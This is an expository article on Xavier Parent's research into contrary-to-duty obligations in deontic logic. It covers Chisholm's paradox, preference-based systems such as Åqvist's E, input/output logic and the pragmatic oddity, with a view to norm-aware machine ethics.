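# Xavier Parent on contrary-to-duty obligations and their role in machine ethics

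## Contrary-to-duty obligations and why standard deontic logic fails on them

A contrary-to-duty (CTD) obligation is an obligation that comes into force when someone violates another obligation. Suppose you promise a friend on Monday that you will help her on Friday. Your primary obligation is to keep the promise. If you break it, you have a contrary-to-duty obligation to apologise when you next see her. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, which uses a version of this example, such obligations are important because most people neglect their primary duties from time to time, and what they do next still matters.

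Machines that operate under norms need rules of this kind too. A library may require readers to return books within three weeks, but some readers won't, and the library's database must be able to record this without treating it as an error. McNamara and Prakken, in the *Introduction* to a volume on norms and information systems, give this example alongside fault-tolerant computer systems, whose designers must specify what corrective action to take after a failure. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013) argue similarly in *Deontic Logic* that an autonomous software agent that can choose whether to follow a social norm must consider both possibilities when deciding what to do.

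Xavier Parent, who co-wrote that chapter, is a French logician at TU Wien in Vienna. Parent's CV (2026) lists a 2002 doctorate in philosophy, on conditional obligation, and a 2025 habilitation in computer science titled "If, Then, Ought". Parent mainly works on finding complete sets of axioms for logics of conditional obligation and on automating those logics with theorem provers. In a 2003 paper, Parent connected CTD obligations with what sociologists call remedial interchange, the apologies and requests by which people repair or forestall an offence. The idea goes back to the doctorate, which Parent summarised in *Non-monotonic logic and modes of argumentation*: when people learn that someone has broken an obligation, they minimally revise their ranking of possible situations, and the second-best ones become the best. Parent thinks computer scientists should read more philosophy, and that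 doing so will make machine ethics more trustworthy and more nuanced.

### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It became an academic subject with a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who noticed that these concepts relate to each other much as necessity and possibility do. An act is permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory, just as a statement is possible if its negation is not necessary.

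Standard deontic logic (SDL), which modal logicians call KD, grew out of this analogy. It adds one operator, O, to propositional logic, where Op means "it ought to be that p". Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give its two axioms as follows.

- **K:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- **D:** ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Under axiom K, if a conditional and its first part are both obligatory, so is its second part. Axiom D rules out anything being both obligatory and forbidden. The rule of necessitation makes every theorem of the logic obligatory. Together with K, it makes whatever follows logically from an obligation obligatory too. Much of the trouble below comes from the arrow, which is the material conditional of propositional logic and is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

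SDL also has a simple interpretation in terms of possible worlds. Each world has a non-empty set of ideal alternatives, worlds in which everything goes as it should, and Op is true when p holds in all of them. This divides worlds only into the ideal and the rest. Broersen and colleagues call the name "standard deontic logic" a misnomer, because deontic logicians no longer regard the system as a standard. One of the main reasons they don't is the way it handles CTD obligations.

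### Chisholm's four sentences

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised the problem in 1963 with a short story about a man, usually called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go to the help of his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

Sentence 3 is the CTD obligation. A formal version of the story should be consistent, since the four sentences can all be true together. The four formulas should also be independent, meaning that none of them follows from the others, because each sentence tells us something new. Intuitively, as *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) puts it, the secondary obligation should hold in spite of the violation: a manager who does not review a budget ought not to submit it, even though she ought to have reviewed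 it.

Let g stand for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The most literal translation into SDL keeps the word order of the English, so that the "ought" covers the whole conditional in sentence 2 and only the second half in sentence 3. A contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. Og (sentence 1)
2. O(g → t) (sentence 2)
3. ¬g → O¬t (sentence 3)
4. ¬g (sentence 4)
5. Ot (from 1 and 2, by axiom K)
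6. O¬t (from 3 and 4, by modus ponens)
7. Ot ∧ O¬t (from 5 and 6)
8. ¬(Ot ∧ O¬t) (axiom D)

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Given the fact that Jones stayed at home, a program using SDL would derive that every act is both obligatory and forbidden.

Some philosophers already reject axiom D because they think genuine moral dilemmas exist. Dropping it removes the formal contradiction, but Ot and O¬t are both still derivable, so Jones faces a dilemma that is not in the story. Worse, the pair still makes everything obligatory. For any r, t → (¬t → r) is a theorem of propositional logic, so necessitation makes it obligatory, and two uses of K with Ot and O¬t then yield Or. Logicians call this result deontic explosion.

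The explosion is also fairly hard to contain. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested combining two obligations into one only when it is possible to fulfil both. In *Detachment in Normative Systems*, Parent and van der Torre (2017) show that this restriction is too weak on its own. From Ot the logic still derives O(t ∨ r), since t ∨ r follows from t. That obligation is compatible with O¬t, so the two may combine into O(¬t ∧ r), which gives Or. The explosion returns even though the combined obligations are consistent with each other.

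The other obvious repair is to translate the conditionals differently. Sentence 2 could become g → Ot, to match sentence 3, or sentence 3 could become O(¬g → ¬t), to match sentence 2. Either change removes the contradiction, but at the cost of independence. The formula g → Ot follows from ¬g alone, because a material conditional with a false first part is automatically true. And O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og alone, because ¬g → ¬t is a logical consequence of g. The four possible combinations come out like this:

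| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Consistent? | Redundant formulas | What Jones ought to do about telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | No | – | Everything follows |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Yes | Sentence 2 | Not tell |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Yes | Sentence 3 | Tell |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Yes | Both | No answer |

The redundancy is a serious problem because Og implies O(¬g → t) as well as O(¬g → ¬t). In SDL, "if Jones does not go, he does not tell them" and "if Jones does not go, he tells them" are therefore equally obligatory, and would be even if Chisholm had never written sentence 3. In possible-worlds terms, Jones goes in every ideal world, so the ideal worlds provide no basis for distinguishing a good way of staying at home from a bad one.

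The second row of the table gives the right verdict on telling, but the redundancy is still a problem. The translation of sentence 2 is empty, because ¬g entails g → O¬t just as well as g → Ot. The row also implies that Jones ought both to go and not to tell them he is coming, an instance of the pragmatic oddity.

### Factual and deontic detachment

The clash between lines 5 and 6 of the derivation is a clash between two ways of getting from a conditional obligation to an unconditional one. To see them clearly it helps to set the material conditional aside. Write ○(B/A) for "if A, B is obligatory", without yet deciding what makes such a statement true, and write ○B for "B is obligatory" with no condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* then distinguishes two principles:

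- **Factual detachment:** from A and ○(B/A), infer ○B.
- **Deontic detachment:** from ○A and ○(B/A), infer ○B.

Factual detachment derives an obligation from a conditional obligation and the fact that its condition holds. In Chisholm's story, Jones does not go (¬g), and if he does not go he ought not to tell, so he ought not to tell (O¬t). Deontic detachment derives an obligation from a conditional obligation and an obligation to meet its condition. Jones ought to go (Og), and if he goes he ought to tell, so he ought to tell (Ot). SDL allows both inferences, the first by modus ponens when the conditional is written ¬g → O¬t, and the second by axiom K when it is written O(g → t). A new notation for conditional obligation does not solve the problem by itself, because any logic that accepts both principles without restriction still implies that Jones ought to tell and ought not to tell.

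Parent and van der Torre consider whether one could accept this outcome and read the story as a dilemma. They report a consensus against this reading. Jones put himself in a bad situation, but there is a sensible answer to what he should do about the phone call.

At least one of these principles therefore has to be given up or restricted, though there is a good argument for each. Without factual detachment, a conditional obligation seems pointless, because its condition could come true and still nobody would be obliged to do anything. Parent and van der Torre (2014), in *Aggregative Deontic Detachment for Normative Reasoning*, go further and treat detachment as part of what "if" means, so that someone who says "if a, then x" and accepts a but refuses to conclude x has not understood the conditional. They are more doubtful about deontic detachment, and borrow an example from the philosopher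 John Broome. You ought to exercise hard every day, and if you exercise hard every day, you ought to eat heartily. It doesn't seem to follow that you ought to eat heartily, because you may not in fact exercise.

Defenders of deontic detachment reply that breaking one obligation should not release anyone from the obligations that depend on it. If Jones must go, and must tell them if he goes, then planning to stay at home excuses him from neither obligation. Defenders can also object that factual detachment has unpleasant consequences. Suppose Doe is going to kill his mother, and that if he kills her he ought to kill her gently. Factual detachment then implies that Doe ought to kill her gently, even though he could avoid killing her at all.

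That example, from James Forrester's "gentle murderer" paradox of 1984, also shows that giving up deontic detachment would not fix SDL. Killing gently entails killing, so if Doe ought to kill his mother gently, SDL implies that he ought to kill her, which contradicts his obligation not to. Chisholm's paradox arises from using factual and deontic detachment together, but factual detachment can lead to a contradiction without deontic detachment.

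Loewer and Belzer, in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, conclude that there are two different notions of conditional obligation, each of which captures only part of what people mean by "ought". Other logicians have tried to keep both principles by restricting when they apply. In one version, deontic detachment holds until it is settled that Jones will not go, and factual detachment applies from then on. This works for the broken promise, where the apology comes after the offence, but less well for Jones, who would normally phone before setting out, when he could still change his mind. Some CTD cases also involve no sequence of events. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot imagined neighbourhood rules under which there ought to be no dogs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs. The dog and the sign can be there at the same time, and the puzzle arises without anyone doing anything.

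Researchers are still making new proposals. For example, *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming, to represent norms as constraints that other conditions can preempt.

### Two families of alternatives

In their 2017 paper, Parent and van der Torre trace the paradoxes to a confusion of two contexts. A primary obligation belongs to the ideal state of affairs, while a CTD obligation belongs to a state in which a violation has occurred. The problematic derivations go from an obligation for the ideal state to one for the violation state, so a better logic has to keep the two states separate.

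Parent divides the logics designed to handle contrary-to-duty obligations into two families, and has worked on both. Preference-based logics keep possible worlds but rank them by how good they are, so that some of the worlds in which Jones stays at home can be better than others. Parent's main example is system E, by the Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist. Norm-based logics start from an explicit list of norms and compute which obligations follow from them in a given situation. Parent has studied one such framework, input/output logic, with Leendert van der Torre. Benzmüller and colleagues make the same division, between a modal and a norm-based paradigm, but add that it is neither exhaustive nor exclusive, since some systems combine the two. They built LogiKEy, a framework for testing such logics by computer, partly because they expect the search for the most suitable one to continue for quite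 some time.

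## Ranking possible worlds by how good they are

Preference-based logics rank possible worlds, so unlike SDL, they can compare two worlds in which Jones stays at home. The logician Bengt Hansson and the philosopher David Lewis developed this approach around 1970, and Åqvist built three systems, E, F and G, on it. E is the weakest, and Benzmüller and colleagues use it as their worked example of a logic encoded in LogiKEy.

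### System E

A model of E has a set of possible worlds and a betterness relation, which holds between two worlds when the first is at least as good as the second. A world is strictly better than another if it is at least as good as the other but not vice versa. Call a world in which A is true an A-world. Then:

- **best(A)** is the set of A-worlds for which there is no strictly better A-world.
- **○(B/A)** is true if and only if every world in best(A) is a B-world.

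In an unconditional obligation ○B, the condition is a tautology, which is true in every world, so B has to hold in the best worlds overall. Some authors define "best" more strictly, requiring a best A-world to be at least as good as every other A-world. Parent and Benzmüller (2023) point out in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* that the two definitions agree only if the ranking has no gaps, where a gap is a pair of worlds neither of which is at least as good as the other.

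System E places no condition on the betterness relation. The relation need not be transitive, and there may be no best A-worlds, since every A-world might have a better one. In that case ○(B/A) is true for every B, because there is no best A-world to make it false. System F rules this out by requiring at least one best A-world whenever A is possible. G also requires betterness to be transitive and every two worlds to be comparable.

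Åqvist gave axioms for E but left open whether they were complete, that is, whether every formula true in all of these models can be derived from them. Parent proved that they are complete under either definition of "best". This makes E a fairly neutral starting point. For example, philosophers disagree about whether "better than" is transitive, and E can be used without settling that question.

### Chisholm's story in four worlds

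Chisholm's story involves two yes-or-no questions, whether Jones goes (g) and whether he tells his neighbours he is coming (t), so four worlds are enough to model it. Suppose they rank as follows.

| World | Does Jones go? | Does he tell them? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | Yes | Yes | Best |
| w2 | No | No | Second |
| w3 | Yes | No | Joint last |
| w4 | No | Yes | Joint last |

All four of Chisholm's sentences are true at w2:

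1. Jones ought to go, ○g. The best world overall is w1, and he goes there.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them, ○(t/g). He goes in w1 and w3. The better of these is w1, and he tells them there.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them, ○(¬t/¬g). He stays at home in w2 and w4. The better of these is w2, and he does not tell them there.
4. Jones does not go, ¬g. This is true at w2.

The set is therefore consistent. It is also free of redundancy, because for each sentence there is a model in which it alone is false. Swapping w2 and w4 in the ranking makes only sentence 3 false, swapping w1 and w3 makes only sentence 2 false, and swapping w1 and w2 makes only sentence 1 false. Keeping the ranking but placing Jones in w1 makes only sentence 4 false. In SDL, none of the four translations makes the set both consistent and free of redundancy.

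The story doesn't fix the whole ranking. It requires w1 to be better than w2 and w3, and w2 to be better than w4, but turning up unannounced (w3) could just as well rank above staying at home.

The model works because a more specific condition can change which worlds are best. Jones tells his neighbours in w1, the best world, so ○t is true. The condition that he does not go excludes w1 and leaves w2 as the best world, so ○(t/¬g) is false. The inference from ○(B/A) to ○(B/A∧C), called strengthening of the antecedent, is therefore invalid in E. If it were valid, ○t would imply ○(t/¬g), which conflicts with sentence 3. Even in E, two opposite obligations under the same condition make everything obligatory under that condition, so everything would be obligatory if Jones does not go.

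### Getting from a fact to an obligation

Deontic detachment is valid in E, so ○g and ○(t/g) together imply ○t. This is because, if all the best worlds are g-worlds, they are also the best g-worlds, and whatever is obligatory given g holds in them. The logic therefore still implies that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, even though he is staying at home, and ○¬t is false in the model.

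○t is best read as an obligation that holds when we know nothing about what Jones will do, though it sounds like bad advice. If Jones stays at home, the advice for him is ○(¬t/¬g), but this is still a conditional. We cannot infer ○¬t from it and ¬g, because factual detachment is invalid in E. At w2, ¬g and ○(¬t/¬g) are both true, but ○¬t is false.

E does have a weaker rule, called strong factual detachment. The formula □A means that A is settled, or true at every world in the model. From □A and ○(B/A), one may infer ○B, because if every world is an A-world, the best A-worlds are the best worlds. The inference is not justified if we know only that A is true at the actual world. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, who defended this rule in the 1990s, took it to mean that a CTD obligation stays conditional as long as the violation is avoidable.

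However, the rule doesn't resolve Chisholm's story as it stands. If ¬g is settled while ○g is still among the premises, every best world has to satisfy both g and ¬g. No world can satisfy both, so best(⊤) is empty and ○B is true for every B. Ciabattoni, Istenič Urh and Parent (2025) describe this problem in *Deontic Explanations in Åqvist's Systems*. In F and G, which require a best world, the premises are inconsistent. In E they are consistent, but every unconditional obligation follows from them. One could delete ○g once it is settled that Jones will not go, on the grounds that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, but this would require an extra mechanism for revising the premises, and Jones's failure to go would no longer count as a violation.

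### The law of identity

In E, ○(A/A) is a logical law, since the best A-worlds are all A-worlds. The law looks absurd when applied to a violation, because it implies that if Jones does not go, he ought not to go. Critics have often objected to the whole approach on the grounds that this law seems to turn any fact into an obligation, and so to derive an "ought" from an "is".

In *Why be Afraid of Identity?* (2012), Parent builds on a reply by Prakken and Sergot and argues that the critics implicitly rely on factual detachment. To get from ○(¬g/¬g) to ○¬g, one needs ¬g to be settled, not just true. The law yields at most the step from □A to ○A. Parent regards this as harmless, because nobody can change what is settled.

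José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who designed a rival logic of CTD obligations, raised two objections. In Prakken and Sergot's example of the dog and the warning sign, one can detach the obligation to put up a sign only once the dog's presence is settled. But then it is obligatory that there is a dog, so the prohibition on dogs has lapsed. Carmo and Jones also asked how something unalterable could be obligatory, since people can violate a genuine obligation.

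Parent accepts the first consequence because by then the dog is unavoidable. On the second point, Parent agrees that it sounds odd to call a settled fact obligatory, but attributes the oddity to conversation rather than logic. Someone who says that some of the guests have left suggests that not all of them have, although "some" does not strictly exclude "all". Similarly, someone who says that A ought to be the case suggests that A is not already settled. This explains the oddity fairly well, but it is less help with the first objection, because an owner who can't get rid of the dog may still have broken the rule by acquiring it.

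### A second kind of "ought"

Another way out is to define unconditional obligation differently. Von Wright proposed making it relative to everything that is true in the actual world. Parent shows that in a logic like E this makes "A is obligatory" equivalent to "A is true". Åqvist suggested a weaker definition, on which B is obligatory if it is obligatory given some true statement A. This validates factual detachment, but in 2012 Parent objected that it produces too many obligations. Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming, because he is staying at home, but he also ought to tell them, because of some more general truth, such as that they need help.

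Ciabattoni and colleagues return to Åqvist's idea and add restrictions. They keep ○ as it is in E and define a second operator, the "detached ought", with a subscript that records the fact behind the obligation. B is obligatory in this sense because of A when five conditions hold:

1. ○(B/A) is true.
2. A is true.
3. It is possible for A and B to hold together.
4. It is possible for A to hold without B.
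5. It is possible for A to be false.

Conditions 3 and 4 ensure that it is possible to fulfil the obligation and possible to violate it. Because A cannot hold without A, condition 4 also blocks the law of identity, so no fact can make itself obligatory. Condition 5 limits the operator to facts that could have been otherwise. For Jones, all five conditions hold when A is ¬g and B is ¬t, so he ought not to tell his neighbours because he isn't going. The older ○t is still true, but it is a different kind of "ought", so the two don't contradict each other.

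An agent still needs to know which of the two to act on, so the paper defines a "deliberative" obligation. Nothing already known to be true or false can be deliberatively obligatory, and an obligation is excluded if a more specific known fact permits the opposite. When Jones knows he isn't going, going can't be deliberatively obligatory, and ○t is excluded because staying at home permits him not to tell. This leaves only the obligation not to tell.

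This is the right answer, though it takes extra work in E. In F and G, an obligation implies the matching permission, provided the obligation's condition is possible, but this doesn't hold in E, so one has to add the permission explicitly or change the definition. The definition also leaves some conflicts unresolved, because when two unrelated facts require opposite actions, both actions are deliberatively obligatory.

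### Won's trilemma

The philosopher Yuna Won thinks the standard approach fails on CTD obligations even though it avoids Chisholm's original contradiction. Won (2021), in *Chisholm’s Paradox Revisited*, discusses ordering semantics, the name that linguists and philosophers of language use for theories that interpret "ought" by ranking worlds. Won distinguishes three ways of reading the story. Jones may still be able to catch the train, in which case he ought to go and to say so. He may be unable to go through no fault of his own, in which case the duty to go lapses. Or he may have missed the last train when it was his job to be there, in which case he has violated a duty that still stands, and he ought not to say that he is coming. Only the last reading involves a CTD obligation, and Won argues that a good theory of it has to meet three requirements:

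- **Violation:** Jones ought to go, and he does not go.
- **New obligation:** it follows that he ought not to tell them.
- **No tension:** Jones does not face a dilemma, and it is not the case that he ought to go without telling them.

According to Won, ordering semantics can meet any two of these but not all three. E meets the first and the last, but without factual detachment it doesn't yield the new obligation. Won takes factual detachment to be restored if the actual world is always among the best, but then ○g would imply that Jones goes, so he could never violate it. A version with factual detachment but without deontic detachment would make both ○g and ○¬t true, so in the best worlds Jones would go without telling anyone, which is the pragmatic oddity again.

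Won's solution is that "ought" has two meanings. Some ought-sentences state rules, which remain in force when people break them, and others state judgments about what is best in the circumstances. In the four-world model, the rules produce the ranking. Jones isn't going, which eliminates w1 and w3, and the judgment that he ought not to tell describes w2, the best world left. The rule that he ought to go still stands, but it doesn't combine with the judgment because the two use "ought" in different senses.

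The trilemma seems to succeed against a ranking logic with a single unconditional "ought". It is much less of a problem for the 2025 system, which meets all three requirements in nearly the same way as Won's, with ○g as the standing rule and the detached ought as the judgment. The drawback in both cases is that "ought" becomes ambiguous. Won leaves open how listeners work out which meaning a speaker intends, and anyone who encodes a regulation would have to choose a meaning for each sentence.

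### Violations and exceptions

An exception to an obligation is different from a violation of it. People who are exempt from income tax do not violate the duty to pay it. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, takes up a long-standing complaint by the philosopher John Horty that preference-based logics handle exceptions badly. Horty's example has three rules of etiquette:

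- You ought not to eat with your fingers, ○¬f.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap, ○n.
- If your host serves asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers, ○(f/a).

When there is asparagus, the napkin rule should still apply and the rule against fingers should not. E is too weak here, because it never strengthens an antecedent automatically, so ○(n/a) does not follow from ○n. E also has the unwelcome consequence that your host ought not to serve asparagus. Suppose asparagus was on the table in one of the best worlds. By the first rule, nobody eats with their fingers there. But that world would also be one of the best asparagus-worlds, so by the last rule people do eat with their fingers there. This is a contradiction, so the best worlds contain no asparagus. This reasoning suits violations, since a world in which Jones neglects his neighbours really is worse, but asparagus is only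 an exception to a rule.

Parent's system therefore needs a test for when one obligation overrides another. It has three conditions:

1. The two obligations require incompatible things.
2. The overriding obligation has a strictly more specific condition.
3. It is possible to fulfil the overridden obligation while the overriding one's condition holds.

The asparagus rule meets all three conditions. Eating with your fingers is incompatible with not doing so, "there is asparagus" is more specific than no condition at all, and you can avoid eating with your fingers when there is asparagus. The rules "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently" meet the first two conditions, because killing gently is incompatible with not killing and the second rule is more specific. But nobody can obey "do not kill" while killing, so they fail the third and the prohibition still applies. Without the third condition,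 the rule about gentle killing would cancel the prohibition for anyone who kills. Parent takes this condition from a 1995 paper by Yao-Hua Tan and Leendert van der Torre.

There is also a practical reason to keep a violated obligation in force. In another of Prakken and Sergot's examples, a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white. Some logics from the 1990s treated the second rule as an exception to the first, so the ban on fences no longer applied once someone built one. A program that checks compliance looks for an obligation and a fact that breaches it, so without the ban it would treat a white fence as legal.

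Overridden obligations can disappear as well. A 2020 system by the computer scientist James Delgrande avoids the ban on asparagus, but only because ○¬f, the unconditional obligation not to eat with your fingers, is lost too. Parent keeps Delgrande's way of ranking worlds by how good they are and adds a second ranking, by how normal they are. Someone has to supply the information for it, in this case that hosts do not normally serve asparagus. Leaving out the napkin, the worlds look like this:

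| World | Normal? | Obligation violated |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, no fingers | Yes | None |
| No asparagus, fingers | Yes | "Do not eat with your fingers" |
| Asparagus, fingers | No | None, because the general rule is overridden |
| Asparagus, no fingers | No | "If there is asparagus, eat with your fingers" |

One world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. So eating asparagus with your fingers is as good as eating something else with a fork, and the logic no longer implies that there should be no asparagus. But if goodness were the only ranking, the general rule against eating with your fingers would fail, because some worlds in which people eat with their fingers would be as good as any other.

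The normality ranking prevents this. To evaluate ○(B/A), Parent considers only two groups of worlds: the most normal ones where A and B both hold, and the most normal ones where A holds without B. The obligation is true if the first group contains at least one world that no world in the second group equals or surpasses. For the rule against eating with your fingers, we compare the first two rows of the table, where using your fingers is worse. For the asparagus rule, we compare the last two rows, where not using your fingers is worse. Both rules therefore hold, and so does the napkin rule when there is asparagus.

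This answers Horty's example, but whoever writes down the norms has to say what is normal as well as what is obligatory. Parent guarantees that an overridden obligation survives if the writer explicitly states that each overriding condition is abnormal. The system also cannot yet give more important obligations priority over less important ones.

The obligation operator now differs slightly from the one in E. Without any information about normality, it obeys the rules of a weaker logic by Lou Goble, in which two opposite obligations can both hold without making everything obligatory. Parent also proves that leaving out normality and returning to the "best worlds" definition gives the same obligations as constrained input/output logic, a norm-based system.

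## Computing obligations from an explicit list of norms

Preference-based logics need a ranking of worlds, but laws and regulations come as lists of rules. Input/output (I/O) logic, which the logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, works directly from such a list.

In I/O logic, a norm is a pair (a, x), read as "if a, then x is obligatory", where a is the norm's body and x is its head. An unconditional norm has a tautology as its body and is written (⊤, x). The pair is neither true nor false. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, explain that they wanted an approach that does not presume directives have truth values. For example, "Return the book within three weeks" may be fair or unfair, but it is odd to call it true.

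The central expression is x ∈ out(N, a), which means that x is among the obligations that the set of norms N yields when a is the case. The simplest way of computing them has three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows logically from the facts.
2. Find the norms whose bodies are among these consequences, and collect their heads.
3. Work out everything that follows logically from the heads.

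For a set of facts A, the output is out(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))), where Cn stands for logical consequences and N(...) for the heads collected in step 2. Step 2 is factual detachment, the core of the system. Logic is used only before and after it, a role Makinson and van der Torre compared to that of a secretarial assistant. Stronger versions add reasoning by cases, or feed the output back in as input. With feedback, (⊤, g) and (g, t) together yield t, an inference called deontic detachment.

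Programs can carry out this kind of procedure. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) reduces reasoning in I/O logics to checking whether a propositional formula can be made true, a problem for which efficient solvers exist.

### Why inputs do not reappear as outputs

I/O logic has no rule that turns a fact into an obligation. Makinson wanted to avoid the law of identity, ○(A/A), which preference-based logics accept. Parent thinks the law is harmless in those logics, but he and van der Torre also give a reason to do without it. The natural way to record a violation is to say that, given that Jones does not go, he ought to go, and the law rules this out.

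There is also a technical reason, which is that adding identity to the strongest of the original I/O logics makes each norm (a, x) behave like the material conditional a → x, the conditional that caused much of the trouble in SDL.

### Constrained output

Dropping identity isn't enough to handle CTD obligations. Chisholm's norms are (⊤, g), (g, t) and (¬g, ¬t), where g stands for going and t for telling. Suppose the input is ¬g and outputs can be reused as inputs. The first norm yields g, which triggers the second norm and yields t. The third norm yields ¬t. Since t and ¬t together entail everything, everything becomes obligatory.

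In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre borrowed a solution from the logic of belief change, which is to remove just enough norms to avoid the contradiction. Parent and van der Torre (2015), in *Constrained I/O logics*, set out the method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of constraints that the output must not contradict. For CTD obligations, the constraints are the facts themselves, on the assumption that nobody can change them now.
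2. Find the largest subsets of norms whose output is consistent with the constraints. A subset is "largest" if adding any of the missing norms would make the output inconsistent with them.
3. Compute the output of each of these subsets.
4. Keep the obligations that appear in all of the outputs.

A more permissive version of step 4 keeps every obligation that appears in at least one output.

When Jones stays at home, the input and the constraint are both ¬g. Any subset that contains (⊤, g) yields g, which contradicts the constraint, so this norm must be removed. The other two can remain. Nothing triggers (g, t), because g is neither a fact nor an output, and (¬g, ¬t) yields ¬t. The only largest subset therefore outputs ¬t and its logical consequences. If Jones does go, all three norms remain and the output includes g and t.

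This gives Jones direct advice not to tell his neighbours he is coming, whereas system E gives only a conditional obligation. None of the norms is redundant, since removing any one changes the output in some situation. The method also handles repeated violations. Suppose you ought to keep your promise, apologise if you don't, and be ashamed if you do neither. If you break the promise, the output is that you ought to apologise. If you also fail to apologise, the output is that you ought to be ashamed.

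Constrained I/O logic can also handle conflicts between norms. If the same situation requires both x and ¬x, there are two largest subsets, one for each norm. Their outputs have only tautologies in common, so the logic avoids explosion but gives no guidance on whether to choose x or ¬x.

The main drawback is that the output omits the violated obligation. Once Jones stays at home, g is no longer an obligation, so a compliance program would miss the violation, as with the white fence. Parent and van der Torre call this the violation detection problem, and it is also known as the drowning problem, a name suggested by Marek Sergot. The problem is awkward because the framework omits identity partly so that violations can be represented.

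### The pragmatic oddity

Keeping the violated obligation brings back another problem, which Henry Prakken and Sergot named the pragmatic oddity. Suppose you ought to keep a promise, and ought to apologise if you don't. When you break the promise, a logic that detaches both duties and lets them aggregate into one implies that you ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Nobody can fulfil this combined duty, and it doesn't seem to follow from the two original norms.

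In a survey of open problems in deontic logic, Broersen and van der Torre asked how to prevent the pragmatic oddity without creating the drowning problem. In the preprint *The pragmatic oddity in a norm-based semantics*, Parent and van der Torre (2017) propose that primary and secondary obligations should not aggregate, because they are of different kinds. The published version is titled *The pragmatic oddity in norm-based deontic logics*.

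Prakken and Sergot drew the distinction between these two kinds of obligation. The duty to apologise presupposes that the promise is already broken, while the duty to keep the promise does not. Both can be in force, but combining them mixes two standards for what you should do.

The paper introduces two logics, each with its own restriction on aggregation. Parent and van der Torre, in *I/O Logics with a Consistency Check*, later restated the rules. In both logics, one may infer (a, x ∧ y) from (a, x) and (a, y) only under a condition:

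- **First logic:** a, x and y are all consistent together.
- **Second logic:** a is consistent with x, and a is consistent with y.

Let k stand for keeping the promise and s for apologising. The norms are (⊤, k) and (¬k, s). Both logics allow one to strengthen a norm's body, so (⊤, k) implies (¬k, k), and the duty to keep the promise still holds when the promise is broken. Combining (¬k, k) with (¬k, s) would give (¬k, k ∧ s), but both logics block this step because ¬k is inconsistent with k.

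The two logics differ on ordinary conflicts. Suppose that in some situation a, one norm requires x and another requires ¬x, and each is possible on its own. The first logic keeps the two obligations separate, because they can't be fulfilled together. The second combines them into an obligation to do x ∧ ¬x. An obligation to do the impossible violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", but deriving one makes the dilemma explicit.

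Even the second logic does not explode, because neither logic has the rule of weakening, which says that whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory. That rule defeated van Fraassen's restriction, and Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre say in *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic* that this problem motivated the design of logics without it. Without weakening, however, an obligation to go and tell the neighbours does not imply an obligation to go.

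Parent and van der Torre prove that both logics have sound and complete proof systems, which means that the rules derive all and only the obligations that the semantics yields. In the semantics of the first logic, x is an output if there are some norms in the list such that:

1. The facts trigger all of them.
2. x is equivalent to the conjunction of their heads.
3. x is consistent with their bodies.

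The third condition allows a violated obligation to be derived. To derive k, we need only (⊤, k), whose body is a tautology, so it doesn't matter that k contradicts the facts. To derive k ∧ s, we would need both norms, but k ∧ s is inconsistent with the body ¬k, so we can't derive it. Constrained I/O logic instead checks the output against all the facts, so it excludes k.

Each norm's head must also be consistent with its own body. This rules out writing "if the light is on, turn it off" as (p, ¬p), where p means that the light is on. Expressing this norm requires separate letters for the light being on now and the light being on later.

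These logics can't chain norms together. From (⊤, g) and (g, t), they don't derive an obligation for Jones to tell his neighbours. In *I/O Logics with a Consistency Check*, Parent and van der Torre add a chaining rule to the first logic. From (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y), one may infer (a, x ∧ y), provided that a, x and y are consistent together. They prove completeness for this system as well.

If Jones stays at home, the extended logic yields the obligations g, g ∧ t and ¬t, but not g ∧ ¬t. This avoids the pragmatic oddity and keeps a record of the violation, but Jones can't do everything on the list, so it can't yet serve as advice. One way to sort the list is to use a distinction that Parent and van der Torre drew in 2014, which counts an obligation as violated if its negation follows from the facts. Jones has violated g and g ∧ t, so the only obligation he can still act on is ¬t.

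### An alternative in defeasible deontic logic

Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2022), in *Avoiding Pragmatic Oddity*, agree that obligations should aggregate only if neither depends on the violation of the other. In their view, the oddity is that combining the obligations gives one nobody can comply with, not that both are in force. But they implement the restriction differently, in defeasible deontic logic, which consists of facts, rules and a relation specifying which rules override which. For instance, a rule permitting emergency vehicles to pass a red light can override the general rule to stop.

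The logic also has an operator for compensation. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory, and that if someone violates this obligation, b becomes obligatory to compensate.

To derive an obligation to do both a and b, one must derive each obligation separately, and neither proof may contain the violation of the other obligation at an earlier step. The duty to apologise for breaking a promise can't be combined with the duty to keep it, because the broken promise has to appear in the proof before the duty to apologise.

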